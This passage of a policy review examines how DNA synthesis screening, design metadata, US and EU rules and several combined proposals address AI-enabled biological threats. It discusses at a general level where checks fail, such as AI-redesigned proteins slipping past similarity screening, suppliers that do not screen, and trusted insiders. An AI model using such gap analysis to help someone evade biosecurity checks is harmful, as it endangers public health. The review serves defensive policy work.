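The requirement for overall accuracy is much looser, at 75 percent. If NIST calculates accuracy from the 400 graded sequences, a supplier could wrongly flag nearly half of the harmless ones and still pass. Tolerating false alarms is reasonable in a baseline test, since a missed threat matters more than an unnecessary phone call, but it gives suppliers little reason to reduce them. The results also cover only the companies that took the test, which are probably the more careful ones.

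### Where likeness to known sequences falls short

The databases classify sequences as dangerous mostly by the organism they come from. As a result, screening may flag an order for one of the many harmless genes in a dangerous bacterium, and may miss a harmful gene from an organism that no government regulates. Abel and colleagues consider the missed hazards the more serious problem.

AI design makes missed hazards more likely, because a redesigned protein can keep its function while losing its likeness to anything in the database.

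Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. The Microsoft-led team found that existing screening tools missed some proteins of concern that AI had redesigned. It told suppliers and the makers of screening software before it told the public, and kept the most sensitive materials under tiered access. Software updates improved detection, but some redesigned proteins still got through.

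The study brought AI researchers together with people who run DNA screening, including co-authors from the supplier Twist Bioscience and the screening company Aclid. This was a hybrid review of a safeguard rather than a model, and it led to a repair during the project. Few other arrangements for biological AI models have produced a comparable result.

The study did not establish how many of the missed designs would work. NIST has since examined that question with Microsoft and Twist, using safe proteins as stand-ins for hazardous ones. AI tools produced new versions whose predicted structures resembled the originals, but they did not necessarily keep the original function. Some designs that screening misses would therefore be useless to an attacker. This lowers the risk, but the supplier still has to decide whether to fill an order before anyone has made or tested the protein.

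Larger experiments are now feasible. NIST, Harvard Medical School and the Align Foundation measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants generated by seven AI models. Models working from protein structure did best overall. A later NIST project with the company Profluent measured about 40,000 variants in just over two months. Evaluators could use such measurements to check how well software predicts function, without making anything dangerous.

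### Predicting function

Abel and colleagues want function-based screening to look for functions that contribute substantially to toxicity or disease in a host. Software might predict the shape of the protein a piece of DNA encodes, what that protein would bind to, or which known group of proteins it behaves like. The supplier would combine these predictions with the existing similarity check, which is still good at catching known sequences and their close variants.

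The argument that screening by function is feasible rests on how rare working proteins are. Even a short protein has more possible amino acid sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe, but nearly all would do nothing. For a simple binding function, fewer than one in 100 billion sequences may work. A working protein has to fold into a suitable shape and place the right chemical groups in the right positions. Abel and colleagues argue that these constraints create patterns an AI model can learn, including some that hold for proteins unlike any in nature.

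To screen an order, a supplier also only needs to rule out a known set of harmful functions. This is easier than working out everything that an unfamiliar protein does, which is very hard. Abel and colleagues propose small models that each look for one harmful function. Each model would confidently rule out the function, flag the sequence as probably having it, or return an uncertain result. An expert would examine the order in the last two cases.

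Screening by function would start with protein toxins, because scientists have studied for decades how their structure relates to their effects and the law already controls many of them. Proteins that viruses use to enter cells would come next. Functions that depend on many interactions with the host, such as interference with the immune system, would have to come later. Because this order puts the most tractable functions first, the early tools would be least useful against the pandemic threats that are the main worry of many biosecurity experts.

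#### Why the predictions are still unreliable

Most measurements of protein function come from natural proteins and close mutants, but sequences of concern may be very different from both. Abel and colleagues say that researchers know too little about where and how the models fail on unfamiliar proteins. Short pieces of DNA are harder to judge because they carry less information. An order may also combine several parts whose joint effect is not obvious from any one of them. Biosafety committees face the same difficulty with organisms assembled from several sources.

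Harmful functions are particularly hard to predict. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for a research programme on detecting AI-enabled biological threats, notes that software for predicting protein function does substantially worse on rare functions than on common ones. The functions that help a pathogen cause disease are mostly rare. Existing catalogues describe only a fraction of these functions that are known, and completing them would mean working through thousands of genes from viruses, bacteria and more complex organisms, which is too many to do by hand.

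Better training data would help, but data showing which changes preserve a harmful function would themselves be sensitive. Abel and colleagues propose that secure institutions hold the data, train the models, and give the finished models to trusted suppliers and software developers. Others would submit sequences for checking without receiving the models. A supplier could then use a toxin detector without seeing the data used to train it. Abel and colleagues want to set up this system while the work still concerns well-documented toxins, so that mistakes in running it do less damage.

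#### The cost of false alarms

Each flagged order takes up an expert's time and delays a customer who is almost always honest. Using many specialised models could multiply the number of false flags. If a supplier ran 50 models that each wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless orders, and their errors were unrelated, about 39 percent of harmless orders would raise at least one flag. In practice the errors would overlap, so the share would be lower, but no supplier could send anything close to 39 percent of its orders to an expert.

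Abel and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may scale poorly across many independent models, and suggest combining several predictions into one profile. Varying the response to a prediction can also limit the burden. CSIS proposes a standard, AI-enabled system that would sort orders into risk tiers according to what the sequence does. Under such a system, an uncertain prediction about a small order from a well-known vaccine laboratory might need only a note in the file, while the same prediction about an unfamiliar customer's order could prompt a call. For now, function predictors are better suited to flagging orders for human review than to refusing them automatically.

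#### Deciding which functions count

Even with a perfect predictor, screeners would need a rule for which functions are worrying enough to flag. Many human proteins bind to the same targets as toxins, and many medicines work by interfering with cells. Scientists have built several catalogues of functions linked to disease, but they have no agreed rule for which entries to flag. Abel and colleagues think the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a recently formed group that assesses the risk of particular sequences, is well placed to write one.

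The paper is a collaboration among the professions such rules would need, with contributors from NIST and its AI testing centre, Microsoft, DNA suppliers, screening companies and biosecurity institutes. If these groups agreed on a rule, every supplier could apply it.

Formal standards are further along for the older kind of screening. An international standard for DNA suppliers appeared in 2024, and a further part on sequence screening is under consideration. Six developers of screening tools tried NIST's first test set, which used pieces 200 DNA letters long. NIST is now preparing a version with 50-letter pieces to match newer rules. The existing tests can show whether a supplier catches known threats, but a high score doesn't establish that the supplier would catch a newly designed one.

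### Telling the supplier what a design is for

A supplier that cannot interpret an unfamiliar sequence could instead learn more about where it came from. NTI and the software company Lattice Automation have proposed the Biodesign Metadata Exchange, a standard record that would accompany a DNA or protein sequence. In *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*, Densmore, Wheeler and colleagues say the record would cover the design's origin, editing history and intended use.

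When screening software gives an inconclusive result, a supplier must now either start a slow and costly exchange with the customer or fill the order without knowing the context. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* argues that a design record would reduce both missed threats and false alarms. For example, the record might show that a strange-looking protein began as a natural enzyme, and which tools and people changed it at each step. Laboratories would have their own reason to keep such records, because students take their knowledge of a project with them when they leave.

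NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025) acknowledges advisers from Twist Bioscience, Aclid, the protein design company Cradle and the US government's AI testing centre, who would have to use the proposed standard. NTI and Lattice Automation have designed and piloted it, and planned to look for tool developers and suppliers to test it further.

The main weakness of design metadata is that the customer supplies it. A dishonest customer could leave it out or make it misleading, and a supplier could not treat its absence as suspicious because few design tools produce it today. The metadata would be more trustworthy if it came directly from a hosted model whose operator had already verified the user. A supplier could then check that the same person made the design and placed the order. Customers with trade secrets might object to revealing how they reached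 a design, but a supplier could ask for the full history only when an order was flagged. Used this way, metadata would mostly help honest customers get unusual orders approved faster, which would still be useful because experts would have more time for other orders.

### The US policy of November 2026

US rules on screening have changed repeatedly. A framework issued in 2024 tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the 2024 framework's two planned stages. From April 2025, suppliers would have screened pieces of 200 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, against lists of regulated agents. From October 2026, the minimum length would have fallen to 50 nucleotides, and screening would have covered sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, including those from unlisted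 sources.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House to ask whether a replacement existed. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a workable system for federally funded science.

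Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grant holder, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Federally funded researchers and institutions | Buy only from Adherent Suppliers |
| Suppliers | Send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener; verify customers; report flagged orders; keep records for at least eight years |
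| Screeners, the organisations that check sequences | Pass NIST's verification; report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| NIST | Write the screening standards; maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it; verify and red-team screeners |
| Department of Health and Human Services, with the Department of Agriculture | Publish the list of Adherent Suppliers |

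The biggest change is outside verification. Under the earlier rules, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to Wang's *The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA* (2026), a Chinese report of coverage in *Science*.

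The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, and the policy will be in full force in October 2027. After that, violations could lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, the same maximum as in the July 2026 policy on high-risk research. A false statement about compliance could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

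#### Whether it asks for function-based checks

Neither NTI nor CITI Program describes a requirement to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. NTI defines sequences of concern as stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, which could include function but doesn't depend on predicting it. Whether screeners will have to predict function depends largely on how NIST writes the list, the algorithm and the tests. If NIST's tests contained only known sequences, a screener could pass without being able to recognise a new design.

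The second stage of the 2024 framework covered more than a list of regulated organisms, as did the government's 2023 guidance. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency, says the guidance covered every sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether from a regulated or an unregulated agent. Both the framework and the guidance used function to decide which known sequences belong on a list. Predicting the function of an unknown sequence goes further, and is still too unreliable to require for certification. NIST could still include AI-designed stand-ins in its tests now and publish the pass rates without making them binding, which would give screeners a reason to improve.

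### Gaps in coverage

The policy reaches only people who take federal research money. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has other funding. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI points out that the policy cannot require them to. A company that serves both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to customers without federal funding has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

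Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but told *Science* that some of its key wording is vague and that it leaves the shortest sequences unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness because they help against any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

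#### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so orders do not pass through a supplier. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also covers their use. A machine may run a job only if a verified screener has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

This is a sound rule for new machines, but Gronvall points out that laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the older machines back. Funders could help by paying for replacements or by asking grant holders to list the machines they own. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) would be well suited to keep that list because it already reviews what laboratories do with the DNA they make.

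#### Money for NIST

Nearly everything in the policy depends on NIST, which must write standards, maintain the list, verify screeners and test them, all within a year. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and that it is unclear whether it will get the money.

NIST already has test sets, monthly results and partners that run the tests. But a delay at NIST would hold up everyone else, because suppliers cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and researchers cannot buy from certified suppliers until the government has certified enough of them. If Congress provides only some of the money, verification should come first, while outside partners continue the work on function prediction.

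#### Work for biosafety officers

Esvelt expects the policy to add a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Many laboratories order DNA online without involving anyone else, and a university that could lose funding over one researcher's order will want to know about every such order. Someone will also have to answer suppliers' questions when an order is flagged.

Universities could keep most of this work away from biosafety staff by limiting their purchasing systems to Adherent Suppliers. Officers would then deal only with flagged orders and benchtop machines, where their knowledge matters. They would still need help with AI-designed sequences. An officer can confirm that a laboratory is approved to work with a certain virus, but may be unable to judge whether a protein with no known relatives belongs to that project. If function-based screening raises more such questions,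 institutions will need somewhere to send them. A Senate bill would create a technical assistance service to help suppliers with ambiguous results, and that service could help biosafety officers too.

### The push for a law

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and national security experts published an open letter asking Congress to require screening for DNA orders and the equipment that makes DNA. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that former White House officials also signed. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page from one of the organisers, the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

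AI companies give up little by supporting a rule that places its duties on other businesses. Signatures from leaders of American DNA manufacturers are better evidence that the rule is practical, because their companies would have to carry it out. These manufacturers also have a commercial interest, since a universal rule would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed rule could entrench large suppliers, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

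The main Senate proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would give the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years, while the November policy allows four years between reviews.

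Suppliers would face audits and unannounced tests, and could lose their certified status if they failed to fix problems. They would also submit information about potentially concerning orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy, so that someone could notice a pattern across companies. Courts could impose penalties of up to $500,000 on individuals and $750,000 on organisations. To limit the burden, Commerce could exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers offer faster review to universities with good records.

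The bill goes further towards function-based screening than the November policy does, as published accounts describe that policy. It would direct NIST to develop guidelines for deciding whether a novel sequence is a sequence of concern, and to research and build prototype "sequence-to-function models". These would supplement the list without replacing it, which is appropriate given the state of the science.

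The Senate sent S. 3741 to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce a new version. NTI would like the combined bill to cover sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 leaves out, and to let NIST test screeners on AI-designed sequences. Legislators in New York and California have introduced state bills, but differing state rules would be harder for suppliers to follow than one national law.

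### Europe, Britain and suppliers elsewhere

The European Commission proposed a broader rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders, regardless of who pays for the research. National governments would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue, a much stronger deterrent for a large supplier than the fixed sums in S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the Act in 2027, so Europe could have a law covering private customers before the United States does.

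In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers and customers. It recommends checking sequences and customers, with more scrutiny as the risk rises. Abel and colleagues cite British, EU and American policy documents as support for paying more attention to function, but none of these governments yet has a tested way to require screening by function.

Suppliers in many other countries face no rule. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The rest often have no identifiable screening because their governments have not considered the issue, though some may screen without advertising it. China has no national screening guidance, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the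 IGSC and attest that they screen.

American buying power could extend screening beyond the United States. US customers account for about 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers that want federally funded customers will have to meet the American standard. Mehta and Hopkins think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Their estimate assumes that suppliers apply the same checks to all customers, which the November policy does not require.

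The philanthropy Sentinel Bio aims to have more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) adds that 90 percent of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, while DNA remains cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. Sentinel Bio also wants public information to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of certified suppliers makes that harder because it also reveals which suppliers are missing. Researchers need the list to know where they may buy, so bringing the remaining suppliers under the same rules is a better remedy than withholding it.

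## Proposals that combine the checks, and the gaps they leave

Each of these checks covers only one part of the path from grant to laboratory. Three broad proposals, published between December 2025 and August 2026, aim to combine the checks so that one catches what another misses. Two come from American research organisations and deal mainly with the United States. The third is a set of recommendations to governments everywhere.

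### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of nine overlapping measures against AI-enabled biological weapons. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the strategy covers only events about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and focuses on preventing the release of a pathogen rather than responding to one.

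The nine measures have four aims, as Axios describes them:

- keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it, for example by giving only legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive datasets;
- make it harder to get the materials for a weapon;
- look for early signs of misuse;
- deter people from trying.

RAND counts outbreak preparedness as deterrence, presumably because an attacker has less reason to release a pathogen that hospitals and vaccine makers could contain quickly.

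The analysts want several measures because attackers differ. They describe six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop an individual with little training but would mostly fail against a state, though a state is easier to deter. Groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

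Limiting the release of a biological AI model mainly protects against people who could not build a similar model themselves. That protection is worth having, but no review before release would protect against a state that can build its own.

RAND calls for wide cooperation between government, technology companies, scientists and public health agencies. Axios's account doesn't mention a panel to review models, a capability that would trigger a review, an official who could stop a release, or a budget. Companies could start some of the cooperation voluntarily, but limits on data or materials would need rules that bind everyone. ScholarPeer adds that several measures would work less well if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. That is a long time in this field, given that ChatGPT was released only about four years before December 2026.

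The strategy is therefore more useful as a guide to where another check is worth having than as a procedure that a funder or university could adopt.

### The Belfer Center's plan

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center also published in August, proposes giving the US government much more formal power. The title refers to the aim of making an adversary doubt that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. The report calls for preventing attacks, detecting outbreaks sooner, tracing a pathogen to its source and recovering faster.

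Their main recommendations on prevention would create separate duties for models, data, DNA and laboratories.

| Area | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Models | Federal rules for advanced AI models and automated laboratories above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability; testing before deployment, monitoring for misuse and incident reports afterwards |
| Biological data | A federal office to oversee biological data, with tighter access to high-risk datasets and more disclosure of the biological data that developers train on |
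| DNA | Compulsory checks on customers and sequences, using function-based criteria, with customer checks for benchtop machines too |
| Laboratories | Biosafety rules that grow stricter with risk and apply to every laboratory, including "cloud" laboratories that run experiments for remote customers; a single law for high-risk research |

A federal body such as the government's AI testing centre would set the standards for testing models. The thresholds would apply to systems alone or in combination, which improves on schemes that rate each model separately. The laboratory rules would cover private companies that are not currently required to use an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). For now, the function-based criteria are practical only for known sequences.

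Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation has costs, and they would ease them with tax credits, preference in government purchasing, some protection from liability and priority access to federal test facilities. These incentives suit companies better than university laboratories, which pay little or no tax, sell almost nothing to the government and would need grants to cover the cost of testing. The plan does promise resources to carry out the proposed law on high-risk research.

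The main recommendations do not name an official who could block a model's release. The Belfer Center does say that US law lacks review before deployment, outside audits, and the power to stop a deployment. Without that power, the developer would have to run the tests but could still release the model after a bad result.

A proposed public-private National Institute for Bioresilience would build advanced biological AI with biosecurity and biosafety measures included from the start. Biosafety specialists and AI evaluators could work there on the same model, much as outside experts worked with the developers of Evo 2, but the institute would be reviewing its own models.

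### The December 2025 recommendations

The international proposal grew out of a dialogue between experts from the United States, China and other countries. INHR, an organisation with branches in Geneva and the United States, developed the text, *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). It contains 20 recommendations and is available on the UN disarmament office's meetings website. The endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosafety research centre, St Petersburg State University and a military think tank in India.

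Several of INHR's recommendations call for the mix of skills that hybrid review needs. INHR wants governments to work with AI developers and with biosafety and biosecurity experts on better ways to assess and test models. It also wants governments to be able to red-team both general-purpose and biological AI models, with testers from many fields. For biological models, it suggests a risk assessment before development begins, earlier than the Belfer plan's pre-deployment test.

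INHR also says that evaluators should not confirm a worrying prediction in the laboratory if that would mean making something dangerous, and should develop safe substitute experiments where needed. Biosafety specialists would have to help choose the substitutes.

A model would need review if it had a capability that could lead to severe harm on a global scale. Each government would decide who reviews models and who, if anyone, may stop a release. INHR asks governments only to consider when limits on open models might be appropriate, for example on the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. It also asks them to consider compulsory rules where competition prevents companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. It suggests financial incentives, especially for academic laboratories, and says investors could make biosecurity training a condition of funding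 for AI start-ups.

The soft wording probably made it easier for organisations in rival countries to agree. It also means a government could follow much of the advice without restricting anything. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis.

### Side by side, or in one decision

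None of the three proposals would clearly have biosafety reviewers and model evaluators decide together whether a particular model may be released. RAND's strategy and the Belfer plan include both professions but treat model testing, DNA screening and laboratory safety as separate jobs. INHR's proposal comes closest because its mixed teams would test the same model, but those teams would report to a government that might have no authority over the developer.

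Some narrower proposals go further. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's expert panel would consider individual models, though it could only advise. The federal agency that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2024 could require an evaluation designed by both professions. Theirs is still the clearest proposal for hybrid review with legal force.

The two professions have so far met mostly at workshops. In January 2026 RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 people to Washington, including AI researchers, biotechnology leaders and biosecurity experts. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how small teams devised safeguards for different points between a model and a biological attack, then worked out what each safeguard depended on and how it might fail. RAND and NTI had held a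 related event alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants there discussed developing access controls, secure computing and auditing together.

These meetings produced policy ideas rather than verdicts on models, so they cannot show whether a joint panel would agree, how long it would take, or whether developers would accept the result. A funder could find out fairly cheaply by asking a small panel to rate models from its existing grants and comparing the ratings with the developers' own. The panel would have no power to delay the models.

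### One model from grant to DNA order

Suppose a US university group uses an NIH grant to build NTI's level 3 example, the model that designs gene-therapy viruses to evade existing immunity. The group publishes the weights, then orders DNA to test its own designs. The table shows how the checks in place in December 2026 fit together in this case.

| Step | Who would see it | What they could stop |
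|---|---|---|
| Grant application | NIH and the university. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research adds a written statement from the lead scientist, but much of that system is not yet running | NIH could refuse the grant or attach conditions. No rule requires it to assess the model |
| Choice of training data | The research group | No outside body has a say. Tiered controls on pathogen data are still a proposal |
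| Training | The research group | No outside body has a say, because the IBC's duties begin with physical material |
| Testing | The group, and the federal AI testing centre if both agree | The centre can report a problem but cannot prevent release |
| Release of the weights | The group, and perhaps its university | Only the group or the university could hold the weights back |
| Use by other people | Nobody, because they run their own copies | Nothing. The host of a supervised interface could refuse requests or close accounts |
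| DNA order | The DNA supplier | The supplier could ask questions or refuse. Its software may raise no flag, because the virus is not a regulated pathogen |
| Laboratory tests | The university's IBC | The committee could refuse approval or require stricter containment |

The IBC may approve the laboratory work before anyone orders the DNA, so the steps in the last two rows can happen in either order. By the time either step happens, people outside the project may have been downloading the model for months.

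Outside bodies can firmly refuse at the beginning and the end. In the middle, when the model acquires its abilities and leaves the developer's control, the checks depend almost entirely on the research group. Carter and Butchello's framework would fill part of this gap by having the group check who wants the weights and why, but it is voluntary. The check in the DNA row will become more binding by October 2027, when federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers.

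The present arrangement may be good enough for this model, which has a clear medical purpose and a narrow range. A high-risk model trained on data from dangerous pathogens would get more attention at the grant, DNA order and laboratory stages because of the organism involved, but no extra attention when the model is released.

The table also describes a case in which the checks apply. If a privately funded start-up built the same model, there would be no federal grant to withhold and often no duty to have an IBC, and the company could buy DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders.

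### What falls between the checks

#### Models that people already have

None of the combined plans can recall a model that developers have released. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that no single intervention can close the gaps that open models and AI-designed sequences create.

Developers also do not seem to have kept the riskier tools closed. Chan and colleagues report that the Global Risk Index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility. Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, so the number of tools that nobody can withdraw has been growing quickly.

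Controlling future models can still help, because an old model matters less once much better ones exist. But more now depends on the later checks by DNA suppliers and laboratories, which can still intervene, and by public health agencies, which can still detect an outbreak. The Belfer plan would expand wastewater monitoring and use genetic sequencing that looks for any pathogen, whether or not it is on a list. This would work the same way whether someone had used an open model, a hosted one or no AI at all, but it would come too late to prevent the first infections.

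#### Private and foreign developers

A US law could cover private American companies. Until there is one, the country depends heavily on companies' own safety frameworks. The Belfer Center calls these frameworks useful but says they are not standardised and are vulnerable to competitive pressure. Most of them come from large AI companies, and a small protein design company may have nothing comparable.

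Developers abroad are harder to influence. Mehta and Hopkins expect market pressure to spread DNA screening, but that pressure does not work on a developer who gives model weights away and so has no sales to lose.

Governments would have to do more through diplomacy. INHR wants each country to name an official contact for AI and biological risks, share information about threats, and consider giving the Biological Weapons Convention a source of scientific advice on AI. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a structured dialogue with China, similar to past talks on nuclear terrorism. Chinese and Russian organisations endorsed INHR's text, which suggests that at least some experts in those countries would welcome such talks, although the organisations do not speak for their governments.

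#### Warnings that stop with one organisation

RAND wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs, because a pattern may be visible only when they are combined. For example, if an AI company closes an account because of suspicious requests and the same person then orders DNA, the supplier usually has no way to know about the closed account.

Combining warnings from several organisations could greatly reduce false alarms. If three organisations each wrongly flag one honest person in 100, and their false alarms are unrelated, all three will flag only one honest person in a million. In practice the false alarms would be related, because a vaccine researcher who works on a dangerous virus might be flagged by all three for the same innocent reason. Whoever reads the combined warnings would therefore need to know the person's job.

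*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pass on some of that knowledge. A design tool would create a record that the DNA supplier could verify, so the supplier would not have to rely on the customer's description. An earlier list of priorities, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also included checking such records before making DNA.

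Berke and colleagues recommend working out the governance before spending more on the technology, and suggest that groups of suppliers test voluntary submission. They warn that institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them. This order is sensible, because records offer no protection unless someone reviews them. A voluntary test would attract mainly honest customers, so it could measure the workload but not the effect on attackers.

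Government and industry also fail to share information. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says AI developers need the government's knowledge of biological threats to build good safeguards, while agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand those models. Much of this information is secret, so a university committee is unlikely to receive it.

More records would not establish what a person intends. Edward You, a former FBI agent, represented the bureau when officials wrote the first US guidance on DNA screening. He recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that they had to ask what people were ordering and why, and made much more progress on the first question. In hindsight, he would have invited people who understand logistics and customer-vendor relationships. A panel of biologists and AI evaluators could also have trouble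 judging intent.

#### Agents that combine several tools

AI agents may help experts as well as beginners. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent could combine biological tools to do work that would be impractical with any single tool. It says agents may weaken controls that depend on restricting one tool or dataset, and that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough.

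It recommends that evaluators test agents and tools together, and suggests stricter access, extra authorisation, logs and human review for the riskiest tasks. Monitoring would also have to change. A reviewer can often find the problem in a single chatbot exchange, but the evidence from an agent may be spread over the tools it uses, the code it runs and the data it opens, with nothing alarming in any single step.

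The Forum's members are well placed to watch agents on their own systems, but they cannot monitor the many biological tools that other people run, and the brief does not commit them to anything. Like the Forum, INHR and the Belfer report call for risk assessments that cover whole systems, but this does not settle who is responsible when two parts are acceptable separately but not together. The provider of a hosted agent is the best candidate, because it can disconnect a tool within minutes. If both the agent and the tool are open, there may be no provider to act, and the next check again comes when someone orders DNA.

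### Why leaky layers can still work

Experts at the Federation of American Scientists (2026) roundtable agreed that layered defences across both AI and biology are valuable. No single layer has to be very good for the combination to stop most attempts. If an attacker must pass four checks, and each stops half of the attempts that reach it, only one in sixteen attempts, or about 6 percent, gets past all four.

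This calculation multiplies the share that each check misses, which is valid only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If one attempt in ten comes from someone whose credentials satisfy every check, all of those attempts succeed, along with a sixteenth of the rest. The total is about 16 percent, and adding more credential checks cannot bring it below 10 percent.

These percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many harmful attempts each real check would stop, and the roundtable's experts warned that poor biological data make it hard to set credible baselines. It is easier to see which checks would fail together. Several current and proposed US checks share a weakness.

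| What the checks rely on | Which checks rely on it | What could get past them all |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research money | Grant conditions, most IBC review, and the duty to buy DNA from certified suppliers | Privately funded work |
| An institution's word | Managed access, DNA suppliers' customer checks, and proposed controls on pathogen data | A dishonest employee of a respected institution |
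| Predicting what a sequence does | Filters on a model's output, function-based screening, and IBC review of unfamiliar designs | A harmful design whose function nobody can predict |
| NIST's staff and budget | Government testing of models, and verification of the organisations that screen DNA | Cases that arise while NIST is short of people or money |

Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring. Vetting users and filtering sequences is a better combination than two kinds of filter, because the filter might still catch a dishonest insider who orders a recognisable sequence, and the identity check might still stop an outsider whose sequence the filter doesn't recognise.

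A layer of checks also helps only if an attempt encounters it. Attackers look for the easiest route, and a customer who finds a supplier that does not screen avoids the screening layer completely. A law requiring every supplier to screen would therefore probably add more protection than another voluntary check on models. Someone must also respond when a check finds something, which is another reason to fund reviewers before collecting more records.

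Plans to stop attacks can overlook accidents. RAND's strategy deals with deliberate misuse, and deterrence does not prevent accidents by the well-meaning hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories in GovAI's "grey zone". Containment, training and an experienced biosafety officer would help them whatever model they had used. These measures also fail for different reasons from most of the checks in the table, so they should have a larger role in layered plans than they usually do.

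### What more review would cost

Mistakes add up for honest researchers too. If each of four independent checks wrongly delayed 5 percent of harmless projects, about 19 percent of those projects would be delayed at least once. Almost everyone who uses a biological AI model is honest, so honest users would bear nearly all of the burden. Some of them are developing the vaccines, treatments and tests needed in an outbreak.

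A sceptic could also argue that the benefit may be small, because states can build their own models, other people can use open ones, and novices still struggle in the laboratory. On this view, reviewing a new model mostly inconveniences scientists who would never misuse it, and governments would do more good by spending the money on vaccines and outbreak detection.

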